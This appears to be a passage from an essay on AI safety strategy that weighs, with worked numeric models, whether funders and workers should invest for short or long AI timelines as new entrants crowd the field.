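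Mainstreaming has the opposite effect on the second kind of work, because improving the future matters only if humanity avoids a takeover. If the entrants raised the chance of avoiding one from 80% to 90%, the same improvement would be worth 12.5% more. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively advise people who do this work to focus on dates such as 2045. They also say they could easily have rated the future highest on short timelines if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. They consider the method more important than the numbers.

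### Planning for several dates at once

Two months later, Ord (2026) argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows enough to plan around one date. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it takes between 3 and 100 years. He gives it about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect would keep about 80% of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain not to arrive first.

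AI governance is Ord's best example of a field that compounded. About ten years earlier, when he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field, Ord didn't know what the term meant. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want to hire them. This partly answers the crowding objection, which assumes that later entrants replace the early movers' work. In AI governance, the entrants needed people who already understood the subject, so their arrival made the early investment in training more valuable.

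Ord expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than later, which favours direct work now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk that a slow project will finish too late. But he suspects that the safety community undervalues work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department.

He also warns that a long wait could discredit the people who raised the alarm. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ord expects a milder version of this problem in 2027, because many people heard about the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, now gives 2030 as his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If nothing transformative has happened by 2035, officials may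 remember the early movers mainly for having been wrong, and fewer people may be willing to listen to them even if they have more money than today.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in the comments that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thought work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. For example, a team that monitors today's AI agents will still have trained staff and useful methods in 2040, but a programme for high-school students started now would produce few experts by 2028.

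Delaney similarly argues in *What timelines to act on* that someone who prepares for AI to arrive early can change plans if it doesn't, whereas someone who prepares for it to arrive late may run out of time. But he makes an exception for work that has to be done in stages, such as building a community, because nobody can rush it at the end. He leans towards acting as if AI will arrive by the date at which one thinks there is about a 30% chance that it will have come.

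The exception covers much of the field-building that the early movers funded, and all of the compounding that makes long timelines attractive to investors. Greenblatt's argument therefore works better for a researcher choosing a topic than for a foundation deciding whether to fund another generation of students. Another commenter doubted that planning for short timelines does little harm if timelines turn out to be long, because AI companies use the possibility that advanced AI will arrive early to justify advancing the frontier themselves.

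### The same boost for everyone

In *Timelines to what?*, a post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, Multiplier, Trevor Levin uses a career decision to show how crowding changes the case for investing for long timelines. He imagines someone who could start a policy job in 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective until 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the two options are equally good, because seven ordinary years equal five years at 1.4 times the effect.

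Levin thinks the choice should depend on when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than on a single date. He uses rough estimates that Greenblatt endorsed, with 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Someone who skips the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. A student misses the first period, but the degree multiplies the value of the next two by 1.4, giving 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is the better choice. The last period doesn't affect the comparison because the benefit of the degree has gone by then.

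He then adjusts for leverage, arguing that early work matters more, partly because world leaders and many others will join in later, and partly because people can aim better at AI that resembles today's. He multiplies the weight of the years before 2029 by three and that of the years after 2036 by a third. With these weights, starting work immediately scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, and the degree still scores 63. The degree would make the student more effective, but "the rest of the world effectively also gets a boost".

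Levin took his multipliers from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey, and he says they may be totally wrong. But his conclusion holds even with much smaller multipliers. Skipping the degree is the better choice as long as work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. With Levin's multiplier of three, the degree would have to double the student's yearly impact to match skipping it.

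The example does less to weaken the case for other long-term investments. A student gives up two years of work during what may be the critical period, while a foundation that pays for someone else's training gives up only money, which MacAskill and Taylor expect to be plentiful if AI comes soon. Levin thinks the field's current balance between short and long timelines may be about right. He considers research designed for a late arrival of AI riskier than a degree, because the researcher has to guess what AI will look like by then.

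### When entrants grow faster

In a hypothetical field, early movers supply 25 of 100 units of effort and increase their effort by 20% a year, while entrants supply 75 and increase theirs by 50%. The early movers' share of the total falls quickly even though their own effort is growing.

| | Now | After 2 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early movers' effort | 25 | 36 | 129 |
| Entrants' effort | 75 | 169 | 2,883 |
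| Early movers' share | 25% | 18% | 4% |
| Early movers' share if both grow equally fast | 25% | 25% | 25% |

After nine years, roughly the wait until the 2035 scenario, the early movers do five times as much work but make up only 4% of the field. If each doubling of the field's total effort does the same amount of good, their work does about 85% less good than it did at the start. It does five times as much good if every unit of work is equally valuable. Compounding is therefore a good reason to invest for a late date only if the returns to extra work don't fall too steeply or the entrants grow no faster than the early movers.

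These growth rates are invented but not extreme. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the headcount that found about 1,100 people in the field, estimates that technical staff at dedicated organisations grew by 21% a year. At the leading machine-learning conferences, safety papers with a detected link to such organisations or their funders grew by about 63% a year between 2019 and 2026, and those without one by about 113%. The unlinked papers therefore gained on the linked ones slightly faster than the entrants gain on the early movers in the example. The comparison is rough because the count starts from only nine papers.

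The gap in growth rates can't last forever. If the entrants kept growing by 50% a year until 2045, they would be more than 2,000 times their original size. Their growth would have to slow long before that, and the early movers' share would then fall more slowly or even recover.

Early movers could make up for their lost share by setting the field's direction. In the accounting model, early movers with only 4% of the field's effort would still influence 25% of it if about 22% of the entrants' work followed their direction, though some of that work might have gone the same way without them.

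Those followers are much easier to win early. At the start, 22% of the entrants' effort is about 16 units, and after nine years it is about 624. If copying works as it does in the urn model, persuading the people responsible for 16 units could eventually direct hundreds of units, and rapid growth among the entrants makes setting a direction early more valuable. The advantage disappears if most newcomers bring their own agenda.

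### What keeps its worth in a crowded field

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who can save money or spend it on research and on influence over AI developers. The funder's savings grow by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% in the long run. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as AI changes. Influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, because developers who listen to the funder may fall behind others who don't. After ten years, about three-quarters of the research's value remains, compared with about 8% of the influence.

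Influence also becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Cook and Corlouer assume that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy only 2% as much as in 2015. The price would then be thirty times higher than in 2022, and money growing by 8.5% a year would take about 42 years to match that rise. On these assumptions, a funder who saves to buy influence later is likely to end up with less of it.

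In most of Cook and Corlouer's scenarios, the best plan was to spend between 5% and 35% of the money each year. The community was spending at most 3% at the time. Spending quickly was sometimes best even with AGI expected around 2050, if research was a poor substitute for influence and influence was fading or quickly becoming more expensive. But the inputs are guesses, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each one, "sometimes no more". The model also leaves out research that others pay for. Cook and Corlouer consider this omission its biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines, and note that the funder's own schedule hardly matters if outsiders do a lot of research.

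Money is most likely to stay useful when its owner can fund work that governments and companies won't, such as criticism of them. Its value is less secure when it is held as shares in today's leading AI companies. MacAskill and Taylor think such investments are most valuable on short timelines, because over a longer period a crash could wipe out much of their value or new companies could overtake today's leaders. A fortune in Anthropic shares might therefore shrink in the long-timeline scenarios that a patient funder was saving it for.

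A reputation for expertise can become more useful in a crowded field, because newcomers need to decide whom to believe. Bad forecasts can quickly destroy such a reputation, and Ord's warning applies to it more than to any other asset. METR's reputation is probably safer than a forecaster's who is known mainly for predicting a date, because METR's depends on measurements that are useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

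Institutions last only while someone needs and funds them. A nonprofit that trains beginners may become redundant once universities offer the same courses. One that inspects the labs may have more to do as the labs grow, provided it stays independent enough for outsiders to trust it. Public institutes have larger budgets, but a new administration can quickly change their purpose, as happened to the American one.

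Trained people are perhaps the safest investment, because they can change employers when an institution closes or a line of research goes out of fashion. GovAI, for example, has outlived FHI, and people from GovAI went on to senior roles in Britain's institute and in drafting the EU's code. Delaney points out that many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence if AI arrives late. If a ministry hires one of them to run a research team, the early movers lose a worker but may gain influence over the whole team. They gain nothing if the new job changes what that person cares about, or if the ministry would otherwise have hired someone equally good.
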